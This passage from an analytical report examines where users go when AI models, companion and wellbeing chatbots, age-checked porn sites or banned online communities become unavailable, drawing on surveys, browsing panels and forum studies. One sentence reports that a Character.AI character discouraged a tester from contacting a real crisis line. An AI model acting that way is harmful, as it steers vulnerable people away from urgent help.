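*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that the suspension had already changed how the market was divided, though it cautions that the attention GLM-5.2 received did not mean developers were committed to it. Later snapshots allow a rough check on whether the change lasted, although they skip July and come from several sources:

| Period | All OpenRouter tokens | GLM tokens | GLM's share |
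|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 June | 32 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 7% |
| Around August, per month | 250 trillion | 17 trillion | 7% |
| Mid-September, per week | 127 trillion | At least 11.4 trillion | At least 9% |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | At least 12.2 trillion | At least 7% |
| Early December, per week | About 250 trillion | 17.7 trillion | About 7% |

The August figures are estimates from Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an investor research report. The September total comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and both October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). For September and October, the GLM column counts only GLM 5.3 Flash, so the true share was higher. The December row compares the three GLM models listed in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to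 7 December with the total for the last full week of November.

GLM kept its share of a market that grew about eightfold. But by September its traffic came mainly from GLM 5.3 Flash, which did not exist in June, and there is no way to tell how many of the accounts behind that traffic had ever used Claude.

Anthropic's share of tokens fell much further after Fable 5 returned than it had during the suspension. No Claude model was among OpenRouter's ten busiest in the week to 15 September, when the tenth handled 2.4 trillion tokens. To have a 17.6% share that week, Anthropic would have needed more than nine models with nearly 2.4 trillion tokens each. In early December its busiest model, Opus 5.5, had about 4% of all tokens.

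Most of that decline probably has little to do with the suspension. Chinese models began to outrank American ones in Yicai Global's weekly count in late April, more than six weeks before the order. Open-weight models went from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 to 78% a year later, as agents began to use enormous amounts of text and their owners looked for cheaper ways to process it. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates Google's first spending lead over Anthropic that year to 30 November, so by that measure Anthropic stayed ahead of Google throughout the suspension and for five months afterwards.

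The suspension may still have sped up a move that was already under way, but market totals can't show by how much. OpenRouter could estimate this better, because it classifies accounts by behaviour and so must hold records for each one. It could match the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that used Opus 4.8, then report where each group's tokens went in the following weeks and how many of the first group came back in July.

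## Companion and wellbeing chatbots

A programmer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 by changing one setting, but someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year has more to replace. Most of the evidence about where such people go comes from interviews and forum posts. The main exception is a survey of people who had used Ash, a wellbeing app that its maker, Slingshot AI, withdrew from the UK in January 2026.

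### Where Ash's users turned

Slingshot built Ash for adults with everyday troubles such as stress, grief and relationship conflict, and gave it safeguards for conversations about suicide. The company withdrew it voluntarily because British rules offered no clear route for a wellbeing chatbot that isn't a medical device.

*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports what former users did after the app was withdrawn. In February and March, Slingshot emailed a random sample of 7,415 of the UK adults who had used the app in its last 90 days. It sent two reminders and offered a prize draw. Of these, 618 people opened the survey, 393 answered it and 364 finished it.

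Respondents ticked every source of emotional support they had turned to since Ash closed, then named the one they had relied on most:

| Source of support | Used at all (389 answers) | Relied on most (384 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| Friends, family or partner | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| None sought | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| Other mental health or wellbeing apps | 17.7% | 5.5% |
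| Private therapist or counsellor | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Books, podcasts or self-help | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| National Health Service (NHS) | 14.9% | 4.9% |
| Online forums or social media | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| Support groups | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Workplace support | 3.1% | 0% |
| Other | 6.9% | 4.4% |

Stamatis and colleagues stress that 53% of respondents relied mainly on general-purpose AI or had no support at all, while only 13% relied most on a professional. But friends, family, professionals and support groups together were the main source for 31.5%, more than general-purpose AI alone.

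The share of users who stopped depends on which activity is measured. While 26% stopped looking for support, about 60% stopped confiding in a chatbot, a figure that includes everyone who relied on other people, on books or on nothing. A regulator worried about what chatbots tell vulnerable people needs the higher figure, and a health service worried about untreated distress needs the lower one.

The 27% isn't a diversion ratio either, because Slingshot did not ask what people had been using while Ash was open. The results don't distinguish someone who began talking to ChatGPT in February from someone who had already been doing so for a year. They also count people, not messages. Although 104 respondents named general-purpose AI as the source they had relied on most, only 48 of the 152 who described its role called it their main source of support. For many of them, it was probably the most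 used of several weak substitutes.

Of the people who turned to general-purpose AI, 79% used it at least weekly. Their main reasons for choosing it were that it was instant (78%) and cheap (74%), and only 18.5% chose it because it helped more than the alternatives. Of 272 people who left usable comments, 92 had found no suitable replacement, 62 thought general-purpose AI was worse than Ash, and 43 thought it was adequate. Eight mentioned using a VPN to keep Ash, which is a minimum because none of the listed answers covered circumvention.

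Overall, 60% of respondents said their access to support had worsened and 8% said it had improved. Among those who had sought no support, 57% said their wellbeing over the past month was worse than usual, compared with 37% of the other respondents. Losing Ash may have caused some of that difference, but people who already felt worse may also have been less able to look for help.

### What follows from who ran the survey

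Four of the five authors are affiliated with Slingshot AI, and the fifth, Kruzan, is at Northwestern University. The lead author, a clinical psychologist then employed by Slingshot, classified the comments. The paper acknowledges that the company has a financial and reputational interest in the findings.

Slingshot was making the same argument before it had any data. Fortune (2025) reported that after Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, people there who downloaded Ash saw a message urging them to email their legislators. The message complained that the law had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm".

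All of this affects how much each result can be relied on, but it doesn't make the counts false. Stamatis and colleagues published their rules for classifying comments, and they reported that some people criticised Ash or were content with ChatGPT.

The results about how much people missed the app are the most exposed to bias. The invitation said that the answers would inform product and policy work, so anyone who wanted Ash back had a reason to reply and to describe the loss as serious. The figures for people who reported worse access (60%) and people who said they were likely to return (89%) are therefore probably too high. It is harder to guess whether the share for each destination is too high or too low.

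Respondents had also used the app more than the people who ignored the email, with a median of ten sessions against two. This skew towards heavy users is partly helpful, because a diversion ratio counts use. But if the medians are any guide, the 5.3% who replied accounted for only about a fifth of the sessions, and nobody knows where the rest of the use went.

The causal claims are the weakest part. An earlier version of the paper, *Generic AI or Nothing*, said that 13% "transitioned" to professional care and that removing Ash did not redirect users towards human services. The published version says more cautiously that removal "was not associated with" such a shift. The survey can't establish even that, because Slingshot did not ask how many people had relied on professionals before the removal. Stamatis and colleagues themselves suggest comparing users in countries that kept the app.

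They also argue that restricting purpose-built tools may push people towards riskier ones. This would be true only if general-purpose chatbots protect users less well than Ash did, which this survey did not test.

There is even less evidence about other closures of wellbeing apps. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that Earkick and Youper, which together claimed more than 3 million users, disappeared from one or both of the main app stores without notice, explanation or referral to other care. Fortune (2025) reports that the founder of Yara AI, a therapy chatbot, closed it over safety concerns although nothing alarming had happened on it. No survey of these apps' users seems to be public.

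### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

Companion users have lost quite different things, and for none of the main cases does a count of destinations seem to exist.

| Case | What users lost | What they could still use | Evidence on where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play | The same companion without it | Studies of grief, not of destinations |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | Nothing from that provider | Open-ended answers from 58 users |
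| GPT-4o, August 2025 and again in 2026 | One model in ChatGPT | Newer models in the same account | Protest posts |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat, for under-18s | Games and storytelling | Total user numbers |
| Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | Companions that users had built | The general assistant and, for Doubao users, a sister app | Interviews and users' own accounts |

After Replika removed one function, users still had their companion, with the same name and in the same app, but some experienced the change as a death or a replacement. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to most other people and things in their lives, including close friends, and rated the relationship as more satisfying. This helps explain why removing one function could matter so much, but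 it doesn't show how many people left.

When Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks asked 58 of its users open-ended questions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that what they did depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as a personality that could live anywhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate mourned it as dead. Most tried to preserve the relationship in some way, but a sample of 58 volunteers can't reliably show what share of users went to any one destination.

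The GPT-4o case is closest to the suspension of Fable 5, because the provider withdrew one model and kept the others running. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai collected nine days of English-language X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, 1,482 in total from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both.

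OpenAI considered GPT-5 its most advanced model, but many of these users rejected it as a replacement because they found its manner colder and less creative. For someone who wants company, a more capable model may be a poor substitute.

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one person posted, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." Posts like this are a poor way to count departures, since people who had already moved on had less reason to campaign for the model's return. The campaign worked within days, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, so many people who had lost access could go back.

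When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026, some users contacted the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have experienced delusions involving AI. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, said they described a void they did not know how to fill. These users had sought help, so their accounts are weak evidence about the typical GPT-4o user.

### Under-18s on Character.AI

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that the company had roughly 20 million monthly users at the time, about 10% of them under 18. About 2 million young people therefore stood to lose the service's main function.

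When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nearly a year later, it had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). If the two sets of figures are comparable, the total fell by 40% while the number of known minors hardly changed, so nearly all of the decline came from adults, who had lost nothing under the ban.

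The count of minors doesn't establish that the young users stayed and played games instead. The company may have become better at recognising minors who had claimed to be adults, which would raise the count even as others left. Some minors probably still chat as adults and are counted as adults. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the ban applied only to users who reported being under 18. Character.AI says it has introduced age checks. Without knowing how many people got round the ban, an analyst can't work out how many went elsewhere.

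The harm rate before the ban is also uncertain. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes tests from late 2024 that found many characters devoted to suicide on Character.AI. One of them discouraged the tester from contacting a real crisis line. A teenager who left a service like that may not have moved to a less-safeguarded one. But the tests came a year before the ban, and the company may have improved its protections in between.

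Character.AI may yet close for everyone. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it will keep the platform open during a court-supervised sale and wind it down if no suitable buyer appears. A closure would affect about six times as many people as the under-18 ban did. Measuring where they go would require recording their use of other services while Character.AI is still running.

### Doubao and Qwen

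In July 2026 several Chinese companies withdrew AI companions at almost the same time. New national rules, in force from 15 July, banned services that encourage emotional dependence or damage real relationships. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by removing user-built characters from Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's largest general assistants. Tencent had dropped a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June, and NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July.

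Reports differ on when Qwen's companions closed and whether Doubao users could move theirs. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* says that both services closed their companions on 15 July and that Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* says that Qwen disabled its companions on 10 July, and that Doubao users could read or export their old chats until 15 October but had to build a new character on Maoxiang from scratch. It also says that neither company let users carry a character's accumulated memory into another product. Sixth Tone reports only that users doubted whether their transferred characters would be the ones they knew, since the servers of Doubao and Maoxiang aren't connected.

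Nobody has published the number of people affected. Doubao had 382 million monthly users and Qwen 167 million, but most probably never built a companion. The last available count of characters is from 2024, when Doubao's users had created more than 8 million and the app had 26 million monthly users.

Maoxiang's traffic figures could fill part of this gap. The app had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak of more than 6 million. If 1% of Doubao's users had kept a companion and moved to Maoxiang, its audience would have almost doubled, and the increase would be visible even in rough monthly estimates. No figures for the months after July seem to be public. A small increase would be harder to interpret because the app was already shrinking.

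Four of the former users Sixth Tone interviewed are examples of how people responded. Li, a postgraduate who had talked to her character for more than five hours a day, made similar ones on other platforms but found that each fell short. Chen, who had modelled hers on a former boyfriend, moved it to Maoxiang and then paid for another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same. Tang, who used her characters to develop stories, tried Maoxiang but disliked the advertisements and the way the AI slipped out of character. She said she had basically given up. Wang, who had relied on hers for advice late at night, said that life had gradually become boring, and her account mentions no replacement.

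Three of the four tried to move, and one of those three stopped. Reporters tend to interview people with a strong story, so these proportions don't show what Doubao's users as a whole did.

According to users' accounts in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), people copied character descriptions, conversation histories, pictures and voice recordings to services that still allowed custom characters. Some connected directly to a model through a developer interface or ran one on their own computer. These routes can leave a person talking to a model without the age checks and crisis referral that a consumer app might add.

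### Distress in users' forums

Do and colleagues' study of 30 disruptions on 19 platforms is the broadest evidence on how companion users react. Nineteen of the disruptions had a clear start date and enough Reddit discussion to analyse. The researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the affected platforms, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after.

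The researchers then classified every post and comment using software from earlier studies, trained on posts from mental-health forums. This gave the daily share that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. For grief, Do and colleagues instead scored the words people used for how positive and how emotionally intense they were. They call this intensity activation.

Their model is an interrupted time series, which extends the pattern from before an event and measures how far the days afterwards depart from it:

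**expected level = baseline + earlier trend + changes in comparison forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards**

The comparison forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help remove changes unrelated to companions. The model estimates all 19 events together so that a noisy result from one small forum doesn't have too much influence.

After an average event, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts immediately rose by 11.5%. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress, and grief-related language became somewhat more intense. These are relative changes, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, about 2.2% would do so afterwards. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25% for suicidal thoughts, and from almost no change to a rise of about 21% for anxiety.

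Do and colleagues also tested four features that could make an event worse. The clearest was the removal of something users needed to continue the relationship, such as the model itself or the freedom to talk in a certain way. After these events, the immediate rise in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% larger than after others, and the rise for loneliness was about 35% larger. Language about grief became more intense but also more positive, which doesn't fit a simple account of distress.

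Events where the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, had a 49% larger rise in the odds of loneliness. Poor communication beforehand made no detectable difference on the day, but expressions of depression grew faster afterwards. Events that directly affected children or people with health problems did not differ detectably from the rest, but the study covered only 19 events and could easily have missed a difference.

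These findings describe the language of communities and don't measure anyone's health. The software classifies words, and a post mourning a chatbot's "death" may resemble the crisis posts on which the software was trained. The findings also don't follow individuals. A shutdown brings worried people to a forum who seldom posted before, so the average post can become more distressed even if no regular member does. The later fall in stressed posts could mean that people had recovered, or that they had moved to another app and joined its forum.

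The average effect is probably exaggerated too, because the list of events leaves out partial changes that drew no complaints.

### Why attached users try, fail and sometimes stop

The companion cases suggest that attachment makes users search harder for a replacement but also makes them harder to satisfy, so attached users may not simply move to another service while casual ones stop.

To rebuild a companion, a user has to reproduce its description, their shared history and the manner of the model behind it. The description is easy to retype. The history is much harder to move, partly because the industry has no common standard for transferring such data (*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). The manner comes from the old model, and a user can only imitate it by giving instructions to a new one. One person quoted in *When AI Companions Disappear* moved a companion to another platform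 and said "it felt like someone different rather than the one I knew".

Several of Ash's former users had a milder version of the same problem, complaining that ChatGPT didn't remember what they had said before. However, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes Reddit users who treat companions as portable, including some who moved theirs from ChatGPT to the companion app Kindroid. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes users who built replacement systems themselves.

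This makes the date of a measurement unusually important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 attached users try a less-safeguarded service in the first week, and 40 of those 70 are disappointed and give up within three months. A survey would find 70% displacement in the first week but 30% three months later. If the withdrawn service caused 5 harms per 100,000 users a month and the new one causes 10, the rate across all the original users would appear to rise to 7 based on the first survey, but fall to 3 based on the second.

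That fall rests on the assumption that people who stop suffer no harm. If stopping itself led to 3 harms per 100,000 users a month, the later total would be 5.1, and the gain would disappear. The Ash survey and the forum study both give reasons to doubt a rate of zero, but neither provides a number. Stopping could also reduce harm for some people. Chen told Sixth Tone that her constant chatting had become an addiction and had made it harder to get over her former boyfriend, so stopping might eventually have helped her.

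Adding up rivals' new accounts can overstate the number of displaced users, because an attached user may open accounts on several apps before giving up. The few people who chat for hours a day can also make up a large share of use, so the diversion ratio for a companion app may depend mostly on what they do.

It isn't clear whether the most attached users are also those at greatest risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which the most attached users often had low self-esteem and high social anxiety. But in a survey of 612 users of companion apps in mainland China, described by The Next Web, more attached users tended to be less lonely and have higher wellbeing. Neither result shows whether the companions caused the difference. If the most attached users are both at greatest risk and most likely to rebuild a companion on a model with few protections, the covariance in the harm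 calculation is positive.

Some people, at least at first, wait and campaign for the service to return instead of moving to another or stopping. In August 2026 Tang joined other users in a protest on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, and Chen said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the feature back. A survey that offers only "moved" and "stopped" as answers will misclassify these people, who would return as soon as the service did.

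## What happened when websites and communities were shut out

AI companies have released few figures on where users go after a withdrawal, but researchers have spent years studying websites that blocked visitors or banned communities. The closest parallel to a safety withdrawal comes from laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Some sites comply by adding a check or leaving the market, while others ignore the law. Users who lose access to a site that complies can move to one that does less to keep children out.

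### Age checks in US states

On 1 January 2023 Louisiana began requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic. By June 2026, 25 states had passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked everyone, including adults, in almost every other state that passed a law. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, kept operating without checks.

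Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, measured how the laws changed Google searches. They used Google Trends, which scores interest in a search term from 0 to 100 relative to its busiest week, and a variant of synthetic control. The variant finds patterns shared by the states without a law, such as seasonal swings, and uses each affected state's earlier searches to estimate how strongly that state follows them, rather than averaging a few similar states. The researchers published their hypotheses and code before the main analysis, which made it harder to pick whichever method gave the most striking answer. But they had already analysed Louisiana by then, so they had a good idea of what they would find.

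An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), also repeats the analysis about 800 times for each search term, with different start dates, methods and groups of states:

| Search term | Change over three months | Repeat analyses with a change in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | 98% |
| XVideos | +48.1% | 98.6% |
| VPN | +23.6% | 80.9% |
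| Porn | +4.3% | 100% |

The only estimates that pointed the other way counted from the day a state passed its law, when nothing had yet changed for users.

Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48%, but Pornhub had about three times as many searches beforehand. If Pornhub started with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. XVideos therefore picked up just under a third of the searches that Pornhub lost, and the two sites together lost about a quarter of theirs. Some of the missing searches may have gone to other sites, since these two have only about 40% of the market.

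More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first of the three months. A replication by the Phoenix Center, a US policy research group, found that VPN searches stayed above normal for about 20 weeks, while searches for "free porn" showed no sign of falling back.

### Where the time went

Search data don't measure how long people spend on a site. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, instead used browsing records from about 555,000 American phones and computers whose owners had installed tracking software for the measurement company Comscore. Using difference-in-differences, they compared devices in each state, from 16 weeks before Pornhub's restrictions to eight weeks after, with devices in states where nothing had changed yet. Comscore assigns each device a fixed location, so a Texan who visits Pornhub through a VPN still appears in the data as a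 Texan.

Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 biggest adult sites. Almost half of that time was on sites that never restricted access, so the laws had no obvious effect on it. The remaining 2.39 minutes divided as follows in the second month:

| What happened to the time | Minutes a week per device | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
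| Moved to sites without checks | 0.49 | 21% |
| Left adult sites | 0.49 | 21% |

This evidence seems to come closest to a full set of diversion ratios for any online safety restriction. People who got round the block make no difference in the harm formula. The rest of the time split evenly between moving to unchecked sites and stopping. If stopping does no harm, the restrictions reduced harm as long as an hour on the unchecked sites did less than twice the harm of an hour on the restricted ones.

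Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX. Smaller sites in the top 25 that did not check ages had accounted for nearly a quarter of the time spent on such sites before the laws, but they gained almost none of the displaced time. Brown and colleagues also looked at more than 200,000 other adult sites and found no sign that users had moved to obscure ones. Patients had similarly crowded into a few other hospitals when disasters closed their own.

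The 59% figure is less certain than the other two because it includes all the time that remained on the restricted sites. Brown and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to VPNs, but some may come from people who opened the page announcing the block, adults who legally passed a check, or devices that Comscore placed in the wrong state. The estimates barely changed when the researchers kept only devices with more certain locations. The VPN explanation is also more plausible because many people already used them. Lang and colleagues cite data from 2024 in which 46% of American adults did.

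The panel also has larger gaps. It misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are computers, although about 92% of Pornhub's American visits come from mobile devices. It includes no devices belonging to minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might also get round a block easily. But use fell further on computers in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests the opposite. Brown and colleagues leave the question open.

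### Whether searches stand for visits

Lang and colleagues support their use of searches as a measure of visits by comparing them with Similarweb's estimates of worldwide traffic from 2020 to 2025. The correlation was 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos, where 1 would mean that searches and visits always rose and fell in step. Searches therefore seem a reasonable guide to visits in ordinary weeks, but a law could make them unreliable in the states it covers, because people may search for Pornhub and then find it blocked.

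The browsing panel offers a better test. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and time on the site fell by 54%. Searches for XVideos rose by 48%, but time spent there rose by only about 33%. Searches may exaggerate how much a destination grows, because people new to a site probably search for it by name, while regular visitors use a bookmark or type the address.

Searches for VPNs are a much worse guide to circumvention. Nobody could have predicted from a 23.6% rise in searches that more than half of the time spent on the restricted sites would continue. A person can search once for a VPN and use it for months, and people who already have one don't need to search. Circumvention of Italy's ChatGPT block may therefore have been much larger than the jump in VPN searches suggested.

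A site's own visitor counts overstate how many users it loses. Companies that introduced checks have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic, according to Lang and colleagues. Some of those visitors were still using the sites through VPNs, which made them appear to be somewhere else.

### Britain's checks since July 2025

Since 25 July 2025, British law has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks, and the ten most popular in the UK all now have them. Adults can usually still get in, most often by letting software estimate their age from an image of their face. This is a lower barrier than Pornhub's complete block in most of the American states with age-check laws.

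Pornhub says it lost 77% of its UK visitors after age checks came in (BBC, *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*). Security researcher Aras Nazarovas told the BBC that some of these visitors had switched to VPNs and that he believed the rest had moved to sites without checks. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 650,000 before the checks to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November (The Independent, *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*). Many of them may have wanted a VPN for other reasons.

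Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the law, has the best data on rival sites. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) tracks Similarweb's estimates of daily visitors to 58 pornography sites from April 2025 to January 2026. Visitors fell sharply at the sites that introduced age checks. At the 17 that never did, the average stayed roughly level, but ten of them gained visitors, by 8% to 365%. The largest percentage increases were at sites that had very few visitors before, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000.

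The level average is weak evidence that few people moved, because it covers only 17 of the roughly 20,000 pornography services that Ofcom estimates people in the UK visit. Ofcom also found that the number of top-100 sites with checks had fallen steadily since January 2026, because unchecked sites were becoming more popular. It concluded that the checks worked at individual sites but not yet across the whole sector.

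XVideos and XNXX, which took in most of the displaced time in the US study, did introduce age checks in the UK, so British users who wanted to avoid a check had to find smaller sites. Search engines made that fairly easy. In May 2026 Ofcom found that a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors. When the large services all obey a rule, the users who still avoid it are probably spread over many small services, which are harder to count and regulate.

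### What children did

Unlike the American panel, Ofcom's research includes children. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 UK children aged 8 to 14, for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% opened a pornography site, and half of those opened only sites with checks. Most visits (65%) lasted less than ten seconds. But 4% of all the children opened at least one site without checks, where they most likely saw pornography.

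Only five children visited pornography sites in both this study and an earlier one, done before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. In the first study, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on pornography sites, all of it on Pornhub. In the second he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site without checks. Five children are too few to show how common this is, and they were also older by the second study. But the boy's case shows how a regulator could record near-total success at Pornhub without reducing what a determined child sees.

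One other child accounted for more than half of the panel's time on pornography sites. This child used only sites for hentai, which is sexually explicit Japanese-style animation and comics, and visited them on 23 of the 28 days. None of those sites had checks. Among the remaining visitors, a tenth accounted for 78% of the time. Ofcom left the heaviest user out of most of its averages, which makes sense for describing a typical child. An estimate of total harm would have to include that child, because such users can decide the result in the two-group version of the harm formula.

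### Banned communities

Social platforms usually ban groups because of what they post, so researchers have mostly asked whether hateful or false posts declined after a ban. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums, banned several hateful ones in 2015. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) followed people who had posted in two of them, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. More of these people than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

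*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research finding that about 20% of the affected accounts went inactive after Reddit's 2015 bans and about 15% after a larger round in 2020. Reddit's records can't show whether those people gave up such forums or found similar ones elsewhere.

Two communities moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a partner. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) found that both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But the people who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation in their posts than before. Total harm could therefore have risen or fallen. If half as many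 people post, each would have to do twice as much harm for the total to stay the same.

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline in January 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media*, used panels that recorded what people did on many sites. Among active Parler users, the closure raised the chance of using another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on mobile devices. Across all fringe networks, including Parler, these users were as active as before.

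Studies of Facebook and Twitter have found more favourable results. *Disrupting Hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six occasions when Facebook removed the leading members of hate organisations. On average, the organisations' audiences then saw and posted less hateful content. The people closest to the core reacted with a short-lived backlash, then also became less active. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which had an interest in the result.

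*Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examines Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack. Misinformation declined among the removed users and the people who had followed them. The researchers could not determine how much of the decline the removals caused, because the attack itself changed what people were posting. Many other users who had spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily.

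### Why the studies disagree

The studies of Facebook and Twitter measured behaviour on the platform that made the removals, while the Parler study followed people across the web. Data from Parler alone would have made the shutdown look like a complete success. The Facebook researchers might have found some of the missing activity on Telegram or Gab if they had been able to see those platforms.

Researchers also chose different outcomes to measure. Parler's users were as active as before on fringe networks, but activity doesn't show whether their posts reached as many people or had the same effect. On Twitter the main concern was how far false claims spread, and a banned person who moves to a small network does less harm because they lose most of their audience, even if they post just as much. This doesn't apply to someone who uses a chatbot to find software flaws, since that person needs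 no audience.

The people in the studies also differed in how committed they were. Most of the audience that Thomas and Wahedi studied were casual followers who had little reason to look for a hate group once it disappeared from their feed, while the people who rebuilt r/The_Donald on a new site had gone to considerable trouble. When a group loses its casual members, the average member becomes more extreme even if nobody changes, so this loss can account for some of a community's greater toxicity after a move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the same users before and after the move, though the move may attract users who were already becoming more radical.

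Finally, Parler's users lost more than Reddit's did. Reddit's 2015 bans left people on a large site with thousands of other forums and enforced rules, so most of those who moved stayed under its moderation. In terms of the harm formula, most displaced use stayed on a comparable service. Parler's users lost the whole service, and their nearest substitutes were networks with equally loose rules.

### Reddit's third-party apps

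In 2023 Reddit users lost something much less important, several independent phone apps for reading and posting on the site. Many people preferred these apps to the official one, and the best known, Apollo, reportedly had about 900,000 daily users. In April Reddit announced that it would charge for the data connection the apps relied on. The developers could not afford the price, and six of the apps closed on 1 July after weeks of protest.

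Waltenberger and colleagues identified 9,125 accounts that had posted in the forums for these apps between January and November 2023. They counted how many were active on Reddit each day in the four months before June and the four months after July. The daily average fell 22%, from 3,263 to 2,548, and comments fell 16%. Activity in the ten subreddits most popular with these users did not change measurably.

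The researchers conclude that 22% of the apps' users left Reddit permanently because of the closures, but their method can't quite show that, because a fall in daily users also includes people who still post but less often. Even before the closures, about six accounts a day in the sample were making their last comment, or about 1,100 accounts (12%) over six months. On 30 June alone, 331 accounts made their last comment, and another 4% of the sample left in the following two weeks, so about 8% left right at the closure. Others had already left during the protests. The sample also includes people who first posted in an app's forum after July and so by definition had not left, which skews the estimate the other way. The true share is probably between 8% and 22%.

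Waltenberger and colleagues infer that most of the others switched to Reddit's official app, which offered the same forums and conversations. The data don't record which app or browser anyone used, so some may have moved to the website instead. A few got the old apps working again with a technical workaround, but the researchers consider them too few to matter.

Some of those who left went to Lemmy, a small network of forums similar to Reddit. Its active users rose from 1,385 to about 69,000 between June and July, then fell to around 32,000 over the following months. If the six apps had about 1.8 million daily users, as Waltenberger and colleagues estimate, and 22% of them left, Lemmy's increase would equal only about a sixth of the number who left. This figure is rough because the counts come from different sources and not everyone who joined Lemmy had used one of the apps.

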